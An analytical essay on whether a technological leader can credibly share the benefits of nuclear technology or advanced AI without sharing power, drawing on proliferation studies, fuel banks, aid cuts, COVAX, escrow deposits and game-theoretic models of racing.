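The benefits of nuclear technology are much easier to separate from weapons than the technology is. A country can import electricity without receiving uranium or learning how to enrich it. The most common of the short-lived radioactive substances that hospitals use for scans comes from molybdenum-99, which loses half its strength in 66 hours. A country can import molybdenum-99 every week without learning to build any nuclear equipment, though making it at home takes a reactor or other specialised equipment.

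Supplied fuel falls between the two. A large reactor uses about 20 tonnes a year, which could be enriched into more than 700 kilograms of bomb-grade uranium. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 as enough for one bomb. A recipient without an enrichment plant can only burn the fuel. As with turbines and chips, whether fuel is safe to supply depends on what else the recipient has.

### Counting bombs and agreements

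Kroenig (2009), in *Importing the Bomb*, studied the most dangerous kind of nuclear help, which he called "sensitive" assistance. A state gave sensitive assistance if it helped another state design or build a bomb, gave it a significant amount of bomb-grade material, or helped it build an enrichment or reprocessing plant that could produce such material. Reactors, uranium mining and scientific exchanges did not count. Twelve countries received sensitive assistance between 1945 and 2000. France, for instance, built Israel a reprocessing plant and a large reactor to supply it with spent fuel.

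In Kroenig's model, sensitive help raised a state's risk of acquiring the bomb in a given year by 711 per cent, or about eightfold, after allowing for wealth, industry, rivalries, alliances, trade and type of government. Among the 18 countries already trying to build a bomb, it raised the risk by 338 per cent.

The effect is large, but it rests on few cases. Nine countries acquired the bomb in those years, and only China, Israel and Pakistan had received sensitive help. Removing any one of the three did not change the finding. Nine of the twelve recipients had no bomb by 2000, although North Korea tested one in 2006. Having enough heavy industry raised the risk about thirtyfold, much more than sensitive help did.

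*Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann 2009) made a much broader claim, that "proliferation-proof" assistance does not exist. It examined more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements that pairs of countries signed between 1950 and 2000, and found that recipients of peaceful help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to finish it, especially when they faced security threats. Even training scientists or supplying a research reactor raised the risk. Fuhrmann's *Atomic Assistance* (2012) separated the agreements by type and found that those about nuclear power were also associated with a higher chance of pursuing weapons.

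Brown and Kaplow (2014) studied help from the IAEA itself, which earlier studies had largely left out. They compared its projects from 1972 to 2000 with the dates of weapons programmes. Countries with more projects on the nuclear fuel cycle, such as finding uranium, making fuel and running reactors, were more likely to have a weapons programme. A country with 0.7 such projects, the average, had a 0.14 per cent chance of having a weapons programme in a given year, compared with 0.75 per cent for a country with 4.1. The total number of other projects did not explain this link.

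Their most striking example is Pakistan. A former IAEA inspector told them that all the uranium in its weapons programme came from sources that the agency's projects had helped develop. The agency had stopped offering help with enrichment and reprocessing after India's nuclear test in 1974, but making a bomb also requires uranium ore.

Miller studied whether nuclear *energy* programmes affect countries' pursuit of weapons. For each year from 1954 to 2000, he looked at whether each country had a power reactor and whether it started to pursue weapons the following year. The last column of the table shows the number of cases, calculated by multiplying his percentages by his country-years.

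| Country's power reactors | Yearly chance of starting a weapons programme | Country-years | Programmes started |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one running | 0.17% | 592 | 1 |
| None running | 0.25% | 5,606 | 14 |
| At least one running or under construction | 0.51% | 780 | 4 |
| None running or under construction | 0.20% | 5,418 | 11 |

The comparison covers only 15 programmes, so the answer reverses depending on whether a half-built reactor counts. Iran, one of the countries whose energy programme came first, had stopped building its reactor during the war with Iraq by the time it began to pursue weapons. After Miller controlled for wealth and industry, countries with a reactor running or under construction had 40 per cent higher odds of pursuing weapons, but the estimate was too uncertain to distinguish from no difference. In the same model, industrialised countries had about seven times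 the odds of other countries.

Countries that pursued weapons also succeeded at similar rates with an energy programme (four of nine) and without one (three of eight). These results make it unlikely that energy programmes had a very large effect, but a sample this small could hide a moderate one.

### Why do the studies disagree?

The four studies measure different kinds of nuclear assistance. A cooperation agreement can lead to almost no assistance, and Miller notes that more than twenty countries signed agreements about nuclear power without ever starting a reactor. His measure leaves out research reactors, but India used one to make the plutonium for its 1974 test, the most famous failure of Atoms for Peace. Canada had supplied the reactor, which used American heavy water.

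| Study | What it counts | Years | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kroenig | Help with bombs, bomb material, enrichment or reprocessing | 1945–2000 | Risk of acquiring the bomb about eight times as high |
| Fuhrmann | Civilian cooperation agreements | 1950–2000 | Higher risk of starting a programme and of succeeding |
| Brown and Kaplow | IAEA fuel-cycle projects | 1972–2000 | Chance of a weapons programme rises from 0.14% to 0.75% |
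| Miller | Power reactors | 1954–2000 | No clear effect after allowing for industry |

Studies also have to account for the fact that countries don't receive nuclear help at random. Suppose 20 out of 100 countries secretly want a bomb, and half of those will build one whether or not anyone helps them. Ten of the 20 ask for and get civilian help, and so do ten of the other 80. Among the 20 countries that got help, five build a bomb, or 25 per cent. Among the 80 that didn't, five build one, or about 6 per cent. Helped countries are four times as likely to get the bomb, even though the help had no effect.

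Suppliers also choose whom to help, and in *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* (2009), Fuhrmann found little evidence that norms against spreading weapons guide that choice. Kroenig found that states give sensitive nuclear help to countries that share an enemy with them. A country with a dangerous enemy has reasons to want a bomb whether or not it gets help.

Kroenig tried to correct for this by matching each country that received help with a similar one that hadn't, and the estimated effect grew to more than 1,200 per cent. But he could match only on things he could measure, such as wealth and rivalries, and not on a secret decision to build a bomb. His result for countries already trying to build one is more convincing, because all of them wanted a bomb.

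Brown and Kaplow examined whether nuclear help came before weapons programmes, as it should if help tempts governments to seek a bomb. Three years ahead, fuel-cycle projects weakly predicted new programmes but did not predict whether existing ones would continue. This could mean that help tempted some governments, or that some governments planned a bomb for several years and collected useful help first.

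The case against sharing enrichment and reprocessing is therefore strong, since both the physics and the statistics support it, while the case against sharing power reactors is weak. Training and research reactors are harder to judge, because the evidence that they raise the risk can't fully separate the effect of the help from the effect of the recipients' own ambitions.

### Why a reactor can make a bomb harder to build

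A nuclear energy programme gives a country engineers and material, but it doesn't clearly lead to more bombs. Miller argues that this is partly because foreign governments watch such programmes. He examined 60 American intelligence assessments of countries that were pursuing weapons. Analysts had underestimated the weapons programme in 14.8 per cent of cases where the country had a power reactor running or under construction, and in 51.5 per cent of cases where it didn't. The United States was also more than three times as likely to impose sanctions in a given year on a country with reactors as on one without.

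Closer attention also produced more false alarms. American analysts overestimated the progress towards the bomb of countries with reactors 48.1 per cent of the time, compared with 15.2 per cent for countries without them, so a peaceful recipient may face a good deal of suspicion.

The other restraint is dependence on foreign suppliers. When Miller wrote, 31 countries had nuclear power but only twelve made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor. Sweden started its energy programme in the late 1940s partly to prepare for a bomb, but the programme became a reason not to build one. By the early 1960s its reactors relied on American heavy water, and using them for weapons would have violated the spirit of its agreement with Washington. Swedish officials then calculated that reactors running on American enriched uranium, which came with inspections, would be cheaper. The United States kept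 the price low to encourage that choice.

Taiwan faced a similar choice in 1977. At a meeting on American demands, most officials said the government had to accept them, because reactors would soon produce half of Taiwan's electricity and the Americans controlled the fuel. Taiwan gave up its weapons programme, though it also feared losing American military protection.

Dependence works only if the supplier is willing to use it. The United States imposed sanctions on India and Pakistan in the late 1970s, then waived them when other aims seemed more important, and both countries got the bomb. The countries that gave way in Miller's examples were allies or friends of the United States, as he acknowledges, so they had more to lose than a rival would.

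Refusing to share does not reliably stop a country from seeking the bomb either. Israel and North Korea built secret reactors without an energy programme. After Israel bombed Iraq's reactor in 1981, Iraq worked secretly on enrichment, and American intelligence missed much of it, partly because analysts were looking for a power reactor. A supplier that refuses to help gives up the chance to monitor the programme and the ability to cut off its fuel.

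Counting only finished bombs makes the record look better than it is. Miller cites data showing that 21 countries have developed enrichment or reprocessing facilities without acquiring weapons, and 15 of them had energy programmes. Japan and Germany could build a bomb fairly quickly if they chose to. Nuclear help has shortened their conversion delay, the time they would need to turn that help into a weapon, even though they have not done so.

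### Selling the fuel and keeping the plant

Suppliers have tried to share nuclear power without sharing the sensitive steps. Since Soviet times, Russia has supplied fuel for the reactors it builds abroad and taken the used fuel back. The recipient doesn't need to enrich uranium and has no used fuel from which to extract plutonium. The offer is attractive because the recipient also avoids storing the waste. Few other suppliers do the same, because bringing foreign nuclear waste home is unpopular.

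Iran accepted Russian fuel for its Bushehr power station on these terms but refused to stop enriching uranium. In the 1970s the Shah's government had bought into Eurodif, an enrichment company based in France, and lent it $1 billion. After the 1979 revolution Iran and France quarrelled over the contract, and Iran received no enriched uranium. Iranian officials have since used this to argue that foreign promises of fuel are worthless. Other governments suspect that Iran wanted the option of building a bomb, and it may have had both motives.

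The IAEA tried to solve the problem of trust with a *fuel bank*, a reserve that no single supplier controls. The bank holds up to 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium at a plant in eastern Kazakhstan, enough to run a large reactor for about three years. The American investor Warren Buffett pledged $50 million towards it, and the first uranium arrived in 2019. A country whose supply fails for political reasons can buy from the bank if it meets the agency's safeguards conditions.

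Several developing countries feared that rich states would use the bank as an excuse to take away their right to enrich uranium, so the agency's board agreed that members could use the bank without giving up that right. This made the bank acceptable, but it also meant that the bank could do no more than remove one argument for building an enrichment plant. The bank also does not help much with a reactor that needs specially made fuel, because it holds uranium that a factory must still turn into fuel rods.

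All American civil nuclear agreements require peaceful use, safeguards and American consent before a partner enriches or reprocesses material that the agreement covers, according to New Paradigms Forum's *A New Approach to Civil Nuclear Cooperation Policy*. The United States has also asked some countries to give up enrichment and reprocessing altogether. The United Arab Emirates did so in 2009, and this commitment became known as the "gold standard". Cleary's *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel Making* describes how Taiwan later accepted it too.

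The Emirates had no enrichment plant to lose, wanted power stations quickly, and relied on the United States for protection. They now get about a quarter of their electricity from four reactors that a South Korean company built. To avoid being the only ones to make the sacrifice, they have an agreement that lets them ask for new terms if the United States gives another Middle Eastern country a better deal.

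Saudi Arabia resisted the same promise for years. Its crown prince said in 2018 that if Iran developed a bomb, his country would follow as soon as possible, which gave him a reason to keep the option open. Miller thinks Washington should stop demanding the gold standard, because buyers can go to Russia or another supplier that doesn't ask for it. If they do, Washington loses both the promise and the influence that comes with supplying fuel.

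So the governments with the least use for an enrichment plant made the promise most readily. A leader in AI should expect the same. Kenya might well agree never to train a frontier model in return for cheap access to one, but China would not.

### What engineers can't write down

Building a working centrifuge takes more than a design. Kroenig writes that inexperienced engineers struggle to stop the cylinders from spinning out of control, and that Iraq failed with several enrichment methods between 1981 and 1991. When China gave Pakistan enrichment technology in the early 1980s, Chinese technicians stayed until the plant was running. Much of what they passed on was *tacit knowledge*, skill that people acquire through practice and can't fully put into words.

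This sort of knowledge slows the spread of weapons, but also makes it hard to help a rival safely. *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, examines American decisions about whether to help other nuclear states protect their weapons from accidents and theft. A general explanation is enough for simple devices, such as the early locks whose basic design the United States gave the Soviet Union. Complicated devices require engineers from both sides to work together, which takes trust and risks exposing how the weapons work.

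Modern locks are built deep into a warhead. The United States turned down Chinese requests for help with them in the 1990s, and later withheld them from Pakistan while helping it in other ways. Pakistan, for its part, worried that American locks might contain a hidden switch.

RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) draws a cautious lesson from the nuclear locks. Helping China make its AI safer could also make that AI more capable, so it may be safer to avoid technical subjects and discuss risk management and incident reporting. Washington and Beijing have discussed a similar incident channel, which would pass on very little know-how.

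### Can a leader treat AI like uranium?

Inspectors can weigh uranium. For each plant they work out

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock

If a nuclear plant starts the year with 100 kilograms of nuclear material, receives 50 and ships 40, it should have 110. If inspectors find 104, they have to find out why, unless measurement error explains the six-kilogram gap. This kind of accounting can't detect the theft of an AI model's weights, because copying them leaves the original in place.

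Operators also have to replace part of a reactor's fuel every year or two, so a supplier can eventually shut the reactor down by stopping deliveries. The leader in AI can cut off hosted access even faster. But a developer can distill a hosted model by training another model on its outputs, whereas using a reactor's electricity teaches a customer nothing about enrichment.

| What the recipient gets | Is it used up? | Can inspectors count it? | Can the supplier take it back? |
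|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor fuel | Yes | Yes | Yes, as used fuel |
| Enrichment plant | No | Yes, if they know where it is | Only spare parts and foreign staff |
| AI chips | No, but they become outdated | With difficulty | Not without locks or consent |
| Answers from a hosted model | No | The provider can count requests | No, but it can stop giving more |
| Weights | No | No | No |
| Know-how | No | No | No |

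Chips are the closest equivalent to an enrichment plant. A leader could keep them and sell access to them, much as Russia keeps its centrifuges and sells fuel. Their use is harder to check, though. An inspector can sample uranium and measure its enrichment, but a chip running a hospital's model looks the same from outside as one training a model to attack power grids. The locked chips that Aarne and Petrie propose are partly an attempt to make chip use measurable too.

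A fuel bank for AI would also be harder to set up. An international body could hold a reserve of computing power in a neutral country for members to use if the leader cut them off. But the reserve would need a good model as well as chips, so the leader would have to send the weights out of the country. A single theft of the weights would do much more lasting damage than the theft of a fuel rod.

The nuclear bargain depended on suppliers acting together. When Miller wrote, all five of the main reactor-exporting countries belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which sets conditions on exports. AI has no such group, so a leader that attached conditions to its AI services would be competing with open Chinese models offered without conditions.

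Trager (2022) warns in *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies* that once dangerous technology has spread, stopping people from using what they know may be much harder than withholding the knowledge would have been. His example is autonomous weapons, whose software is easy to copy. A state can still partly reverse course. South Africa dismantled its six nuclear bombs around 1990, and inspectors could check its account by tracing the uranium, but its engineers still knew how to build another. If a government deleted a powerful AI model, inspectors would have no comparable material to trace, and the government could restore the model from a single hidden copy.

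## If the benefits carry no power, what keeps the leader sharing?

Suppose the leader finds a benefit with a convertibility of zero, such as a cure for a disease that the recipient never had the money to treat. The leader has no reason to fear shipping it. But the recipient can only give the cure to patients, so if the shipments stop, it has no way to make the leader resume them. Countries that gave up the bomb in return for help with reactors were in a stronger position, because many of them kept engineers who could have started on a weapon if the help had ended.

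If a leader shares only benefits that carry no power, it gives up less by keeping its promise to share, but it may also lose less by breaking that promise.

### What a threat adds to a promise

In the earlier model, the leader keeps its promise of a gift of 5 if R, its loss from breaking the promise, is at least the cost of the goods plus its loss of security. Suppose the leader always loses 0.03 in reputation and goodwill by breaking the promise, and more if the recipient can respond by re-entering the AI race. A gift with a convertibility of 0 gives the recipient nothing to race with, but one with a convertibility of 0.1 keeps enough of the recipient's engineers and computers at work that the threat of re-entry adds 0.10 to R.

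| Convertibility | Cost of keeping the promise | Loss of reputation | Loss from the threat | Total loss from breaking it | What the leader does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.051 | 0.03 | 0 | 0.03 | Stops sharing |
| 0.1 | 0.112 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.13 | Keeps sharing |

The result depends on the assumed value of 0.10. If any threat hurt the leader by less than 0.082, the leader would be better off breaking both promises. Sharing some power preserves the promise only if the recipient's leverage grows faster than the leader's fear does.

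The harmless gift falls short by much less. It would need another 0.021 of loss from some other source, such as a deposit the leader would forfeit. If a leader and a recipient can find such a source, they don't need the threat.

China can threaten to race without any gift from the leader because it is already racing. Kenya never entered the race, so even a gift that could fairly easily be converted into power wouldn't give it a threat worth 0.10. The states that can punish the leader for breaking its promise are mostly the ones it fears, and they don't include the states that most need the medicines.

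### Paying a laggard to stay out of the race

Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager modelled this problem in *The IAEA Solution*, which GovAI published in 2022. Two states compete for a technology that would make the winner preeminent, and the competition creates risks for both. The leader can offer a deal in which the state that is behind gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries. No court enforces the deal, so it lasts only while both states do better by keeping it than by racing.

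If the leader offers money instead, a laggard that stops its research falls further behind every year, until it could no longer win a race. The leader then has no reason to keep paying, and the laggard can foresee this.

Suppose, with figures invented for illustration, that the laggard starts three years behind and loses another year for each year it stays out. The leader pays the laggard 1 unit a year until the laggard is six years behind and has no chance. The laggard values a gain next year at nine-tenths of the same gain this year.

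| Years behind | Value of racing now | Value of taking 1 and racing next year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 4.15 |
| 4 | 3.5 | 2.8 |
| 5 | 2 | 1 |

When the laggard is five years behind, it must choose between one last payment and its last chance to race, and it races. Since it knows this, it does better to race a year earlier, when its chance is better, and better still to race at the start. So it never accepts the deal. Payments of more than 2 a year would persuade it to accept, but the leader would have to keep making them even as the race became less dangerous to it and it wanted to pay less. One large payment at the start wouldn't help either, because the laggard could take the money and race.

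Now suppose the leader passes on an older discovery each time it makes a new one, and that these discoveries are also worth 1 a year to the laggard. The laggard stays three years behind, so racing is always worth 5 to it. If the leader stops sharing, the laggard can race from where it was when the deal began. Seven years of discoveries are worth about 5.2 in all, so the laggard will accept if it expects the sharing to last at least that long. The leader will keep sharing if it would lose more from a race against a state three years behind than from sharing the discoveries.

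Stafford and Trager find that when the rewards of preeminence are high, rivals can avoid a race only if the gap between them is neither too large nor too small. A laggard that is almost level would rather race for the chance of winning, while a leader that is very far ahead isn't worried enough to share. They also find that neither side needs to monitor the other perfectly, which is encouraging because nobody can inspect AI research the way the IAEA inspects uranium.

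Nobody knows whether the gap between American and Chinese models, about seven months on average, is in the range where a deal would work. If AI begins to do most AI research, the gap could grow quickly, and a deal that both sides would have kept one year might offer the leader nothing the next. The two governments would have to agree and start sharing before the gap widened.

The deal also works by sharing power along with the benefits. The laggard can threaten to race because the leader's shared discoveries keep it close enough, and those discoveries are the kind of know-how that a frightened leader would most want to withhold. If the leader reaches the technology that both states wanted, the laggard can no longer threaten to get there first, and needs some other reason to expect the sharing to continue.

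### Why promise the vote instead of the money?

European elites in the nineteenth century had a similar problem with the poor. They could have kept political power and promised to pay higher taxes. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, argue that nobody would have believed them, because the rich would have stopped paying whenever the threat of revolution faded. Giving poor men the vote made the promise believable, since they could then set the taxes themselves.

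A version of their model with invented figures shows when the vote is needed. A poor worker earns 10 a year, and taxes on the rich could add 5. A successful revolution would give him 13 a year for good. He values each year at nine-tenths of the one before, so the revolution is worth 130 to him. If the rich pay only in years when revolution threatens, and such years come with probability q, staying peaceful this year is worth

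15 + 9 × (10 + 5q) = 105 + 45q

The promise is enough to prevent a revolution if q, the chance that revolution threatens in a given year, is at least about 0.56. If revolution threatens only one year in five, staying peaceful is worth 114 to a poor citizen, and the rich have to offer something else. The vote gives him the extra 5 every year, which raises the value of staying peaceful to 150.

A constant threat makes the transfer of power less necessary, because the rich can never safely stop paying. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that this may be why Germany, which had the most developed socialist party of the time, introduced a welfare state. In Britain, where Parliament widened the franchise in 1832, 1867 and 1884, taxes rose from about 8 per cent of national product in 1867 to nearly 19 per cent in 1927. The First World War surely caused some of that rise, but inequality had started falling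 well before it, with the Gini coefficient dropping from 0.627 in 1871 to 0.443 in 1901.

Historians have other explanations for the reforms, including changing values, competition within the elite and pressure from the middle class. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that all of these probably contributed, but think the threat of revolution mattered most in Britain, France, Germany and Sweden.

For a leader in AI, the equivalent of the vote would be a binding say over its systems, such as votes in the company that builds them or keys that could shut down its computers. Shares without votes resemble the promise that the poor wouldn't have believed. The comparison is imperfect, though, because Acemoglu and Robinson assume that an elite can't take the vote back, which is reasonable for a country whose rulers need its people to work and fight. A leader whose AI did most of the work and fighting might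 not need anyone abroad, or even many people at home, so it could take back a say in its affairs more easily than Parliament could have taken back the vote.

### The American aid cuts of 2025

Foreign aid is a fairly good test of whether a country keeps sharing with people who have no power to make it do so, because most recipients could never threaten the donor. The United States disbursed $68 billion across 215 countries in 2024, according to the Thomson Reuters Foundation (2025). In January 2025 President Trump suspended the aid and began to dismantle the US Agency for International Development, which closed on 1 July.

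The aid cost around 1 per cent of the federal budget, which was little for such a rich country. *What to Know About USAID and the Deadly Impacts* (Gelineau, 2026) reports that critics, including Trump, called USAID wasteful and badly run. They weren't worried that aid such as maternity clinics in Malawi would help the recipients challenge America. The government thought it would lose less by stopping the aid than by paying for it, and the countries affected had no way to change that calculation. Other rich governments didn't punish Washington for stopping, and some took it as a cue to cut their own aid.

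*Evaluating the impact of two decades of USAID interventions* (Cavalcanti, de Sales and colleagues, 2025) projected that cuts to American aid would cause about 14 million extra deaths by 2030, while the State Department insists that nobody has died. *How many people are dying as a result of USAID's demise?*, an Economist article reprinted in Hindustan Times, argues that neither figure is believable. The projection assumes that American aid would fall by 83 per cent, but it has fallen by about a third. It also relies on a correlation between aid and falling death rates, which may exist partly because donors favour countries whose health systems were already improving.

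Reason's *Did Elon Musk Sentence Millions to Death by Dismantling USAID?* (2026) makes the same objection about correlation. It adds that the study credits USAID with saving 92 million lives between 2001 and 2021, although the fall in the world's death rate accounts for only 79 million. But populations were ageing, so the death rate would probably have risen without better health care, and aid could have saved more lives than the fall shows.

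Kenny and Sandefur (2025), in *Update on Lives Lost from USAID Cuts*, used budget figures up to the end of the fiscal year to estimate that 500,000 to 1 million lives were lost based on the fall in spending, and 670,000 to 1.6 million based on the fall in new commitments. These are probably the most useful estimates because they depend on cuts that happened, though they still assume that we know how many lives each dollar saves. Some of the deaths are well documented. In Malawi, most maternity clinics stayed open, but the company that ran ambulances from remote villages did not. Health workers there counted ten mothers who had died by March 2025 and would have reached a clinic with transport.

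Most of Washington's global health budget survived the cuts without any threat from the people it helps. The 2026 budget is $10 billion, about a fifth less than the year before. Contracts seem to have protected some of the money. The Center for Global Development found a large gap between the cancellations that officials announced and those they carried out, and notes that cancelling a contract could itself require large payments. Humanitarian grants tend to be shorter, and that funding shrank when officials stopped making new ones. A recipient might therefore do better with a ten-year contract than with a larger gift that the leader has to renew every year.

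American officials have also changed what they ask for in return for health aid. More of the money now goes directly to foreign governments that agree to concessions, such as access to health data that can help detect outbreaks. Some governments have objected that sharing the data threatens their patients' privacy. The new arrangement may last longer than charity, because Washington would lose something by ending it, but it would leave out countries that have nothing Washington wants.

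Aid is an imperfect test because most of it was a policy that any new government could change, not a promise made in exchange for something. Breaking a treaty might have harmed the United States more than cutting aid did.

### COVAX and the Indian export ban

COVAX came closer to a formal promise. International health organisations set it up in 2020 to buy Covid vaccines for rich and poor countries, and it aimed to deliver 2 billion doses by the end of 2021. It relied heavily on one company, the Serum Institute of India, for its early supplies. In March 2021, as infections in India surged, the Indian government halted large vaccine exports. They didn't resume until November, and COVAX delivered its billionth dose only in January 2022.

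India held back the doses because they had suddenly become far more valuable at home, not because it feared the countries that were waiting. In the model, if a gift that had been worth 5 came to be worth 20 to the leader's own people, what the leader gives up by keeping its promise would rise from 0.051 to 0.223. A leader made rich by AI could usually afford to make more of whatever it had promised, so this problem should be rarer. It would return in an emergency, such as a new pandemic that arrived before the leader had enough vaccine for itself.

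COVAX also had its contract with a company, but a government controlled exports. An AI company could promise Kenya ten years of cheap access to its models in good faith, and the company's government could still forbid it to deliver.

The African Union responded in April 2021 by setting a target for Africa to make 60 per cent of the vaccines it uses by 2040. At the time the continent imported nearly all of them. When the leader breaks a promise to supply doses, recipients want factories, which are harder to share safely than doses.

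### Does dependence give the leader a reason to continue?

The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945) that trade gives a state power in two ways. It supplies goods that make the state stronger, which is what a leader fears in a rival. It also gives the state influence over any partner that would suffer if the trade stopped. His main example was Nazi Germany, which concentrated its trade on small countries in south-eastern Europe. By the late 1930s more than half of Bulgaria's trade was with Germany, while Bulgaria accounted for only 1 or 2 per cent of Germany's. Either government could end the trade, but doing so would have hurt Bulgaria far more.

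By this argument, a leader that sends harmless benefits gains influence in return. If Kenya's hospitals run on the leader's AI, Kenya will hesitate to vote against the leader at the United Nations. In the model, influence worth 0.021 or more would be enough for the leader to keep sending the harmless benefits. The influence lasts only while the recipient needs the next shipment, so it gives the leader a reason to supply doses or hosted access, but no reason to supply factories or model weights.

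The leader keeps sharing because it can use the threat of stopping to make the recipient do what it is told. This is a poor guarantee for the recipient, which will look for a way out of the arrangement if it has the means.

Satellite navigation shows how much states will pay to avoid depending on another state. The United States lets anyone use its civilian GPS signal for free, but until May 2000 it deliberately made that signal less accurate than the military one, and foreign governments knew that Washington could restrict it further in a war. The European Union and China built complete systems of their own, Russia restored the one it had inherited from the Soviet Union, and India built a regional one. Europe's has cost more than €10 billion. These governments could already use GPS, but they wanted a signal that the United States couldn't turn off, above all for their armed forces.

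GPS has nevertheless been a very reliable gift. American airlines, banks and phones use the same civilian signal as everyone else, and the satellites broadcast it to anyone with a receiver, so the United States can't cut off the rest of the world without hurting itself. In 2007 it announced that its next generation of satellites wouldn't have the feature it had used to degrade the civilian signal. It can still jam GPS in a particular region.

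An AI service lacks this protection, because its owner can close one country's accounts and leave the rest open. Published results, such as a protein database or a drug design, are more like a broadcast. Having other suppliers also helps. Now that phones can use European or Chinese satellites, the United States would gain much less by switching off GPS than it would have in 1995.

### Delivering early

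The simplest protection against a leader that stops giving is to have received the goods already. A country with a full warehouse of antibiotics or a finished hospital doesn't have to trust anyone to provide them. These goods are of little use in an attack, although, like any gift, they can free some of the recipient's money for other uses.

Delivering early is a heavy burden on the leader when it would matter most. Ten yearly gifts of 5 come to 50, which is half of the leader's output before its economy takes off. In the model, giving that much at once would mean a loss of 0.693 for the leader, about 14 times the loss from a single year's gift. After its output has grown tenfold, the loss would be only 0.051, but by then the leader may no longer need anything in return. Some goods also can't be delivered early, because vaccines expire and undiscovered cures can't be stockpiled.

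Early delivery also creates the opposite problem, because a rival that has already received everything has less reason to keep its side of the bargain. The two sides could manage this by moving in small steps, with the leader delivering a year or two ahead and the rival continuing to hold back. Neither would then lose much if the other cheated, but the rival would never have more than a year or two of protection.

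### Assets out of the leader's reach

The leader could instead hand a third party something valuable, which the leader would lose if it broke its promise. Patell and Guest examine this idea, known as escrow, as a way to back an American promise not to threaten other states' survival. Besides noting that penalties may look trivial after rapid growth, they worry that the government may change, or that the same officials may want different things once they have so much power. An adversary could therefore learn little about the future from even a sincere promise.

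They see three difficulties with escrow in particular. If the United States gets its deposit back on a fixed date, it can wait until then and break its promise the next day. A deposit big enough to deter the United States from breaking its promise may be too big for any American government to agree to. And a country with overwhelming power might take the deposit back by force, though the holder could destroy it first.

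Their most practical suggestion is for the United States to keep many American AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. It could leave them there indefinitely because it would still benefit from them, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its word. For benefit sharing, destroying the chips would be much safer than seizing them, because a host that could run them itself would have gained compute.

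They also suggest depositing things that AI wouldn't make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts, or adding to the deposit as the economy grows. But a leader that had become secure could stop adding to it.

The leader would be much less tempted to stop shipping medicine than to conquer an adversary, so a much smaller penalty might prevent it. After the growth, the harmless gift costs the leader only 0.005 a year. Suppose the loss of reputation from stopping has shrunk to 0.003, a tenth of what it was. The leader would then stop. Forfeiting a deposit of 3 would add another 0.003, bringing the penalty to 0.006, more than the leader would save that year. But it would lose the deposit only once and save the cost of the gift every year. If it valued each year at nine-tenths of the one before, the total savings would be worth about 50 in the same units as the deposit, and the deposit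 would have to be nearly that large.

The leader could afford a deposit of 50 after the growth, but that would be half of a year's output when it first made the promise. A promise of 5 per cent of output would be even harder to secure, because the deposit would have to grow with the economy.

Real deposits have a mixed record. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western governments froze about $300 billion that its central bank held abroad. This was easy because Russia couldn't reach the money. But the risk of losing it hadn't prevented the invasion, perhaps because Moscow didn't expect the freeze.

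Patell and Guest point to a rule that made a penalty nearly automatic. Under the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, any participant could complain to the UN Security Council about a serious breach, and the old sanctions would return unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany used the rule in 2025. A benefit-sharing fund could similarly keep paying recipients unless the leader persuaded the other members to stop it. To pay 5 a year from a 5 per cent return, the fund would need 100, which is a year of the leader's output before the growth and a tenth of a year's output after it. The fund would also have to invest the money where the leader couldn't seize it, but the most profitable investments might well be the leader's own AI companies.

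### Tools that only defend

Defensive tools are the other benefit that might last once shared. A leader could vaccinate another country's population, put air filters in its public buildings, or use its own AI to find and repair weaknesses in the country's power grid software. The leader couldn't undo these things later, and they would be of little help to a country that wanted to attack the leader.

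Some defences are more dangerous to share. A country that could stop every incoming missile could attack others without fearing retaliation, so a leader would hesitate to give a missile shield to a rival. Patell and Guest discuss "active shields", weapons built to fire only in response to an attack. They write about American weapons, but a leader could build the same limits into whatever it gave away. They warn that both sides would have reasons to fool the weapon about whether an attack had begun. A geographical limit is easier to enforce, because it depends only on the weapon's location. An interceptor that worked only in the recipient's own airspace would protect the recipient's cities but be of little use in an invasion.

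Defences also give the recipient a little leverage, since a leader can't so easily intimidate a country it can't easily hurt. But they protect the recipient more from attack than from neglect. If the leader lost interest, the air filters would keep working, but the recipient would still have no way to get the next cure.
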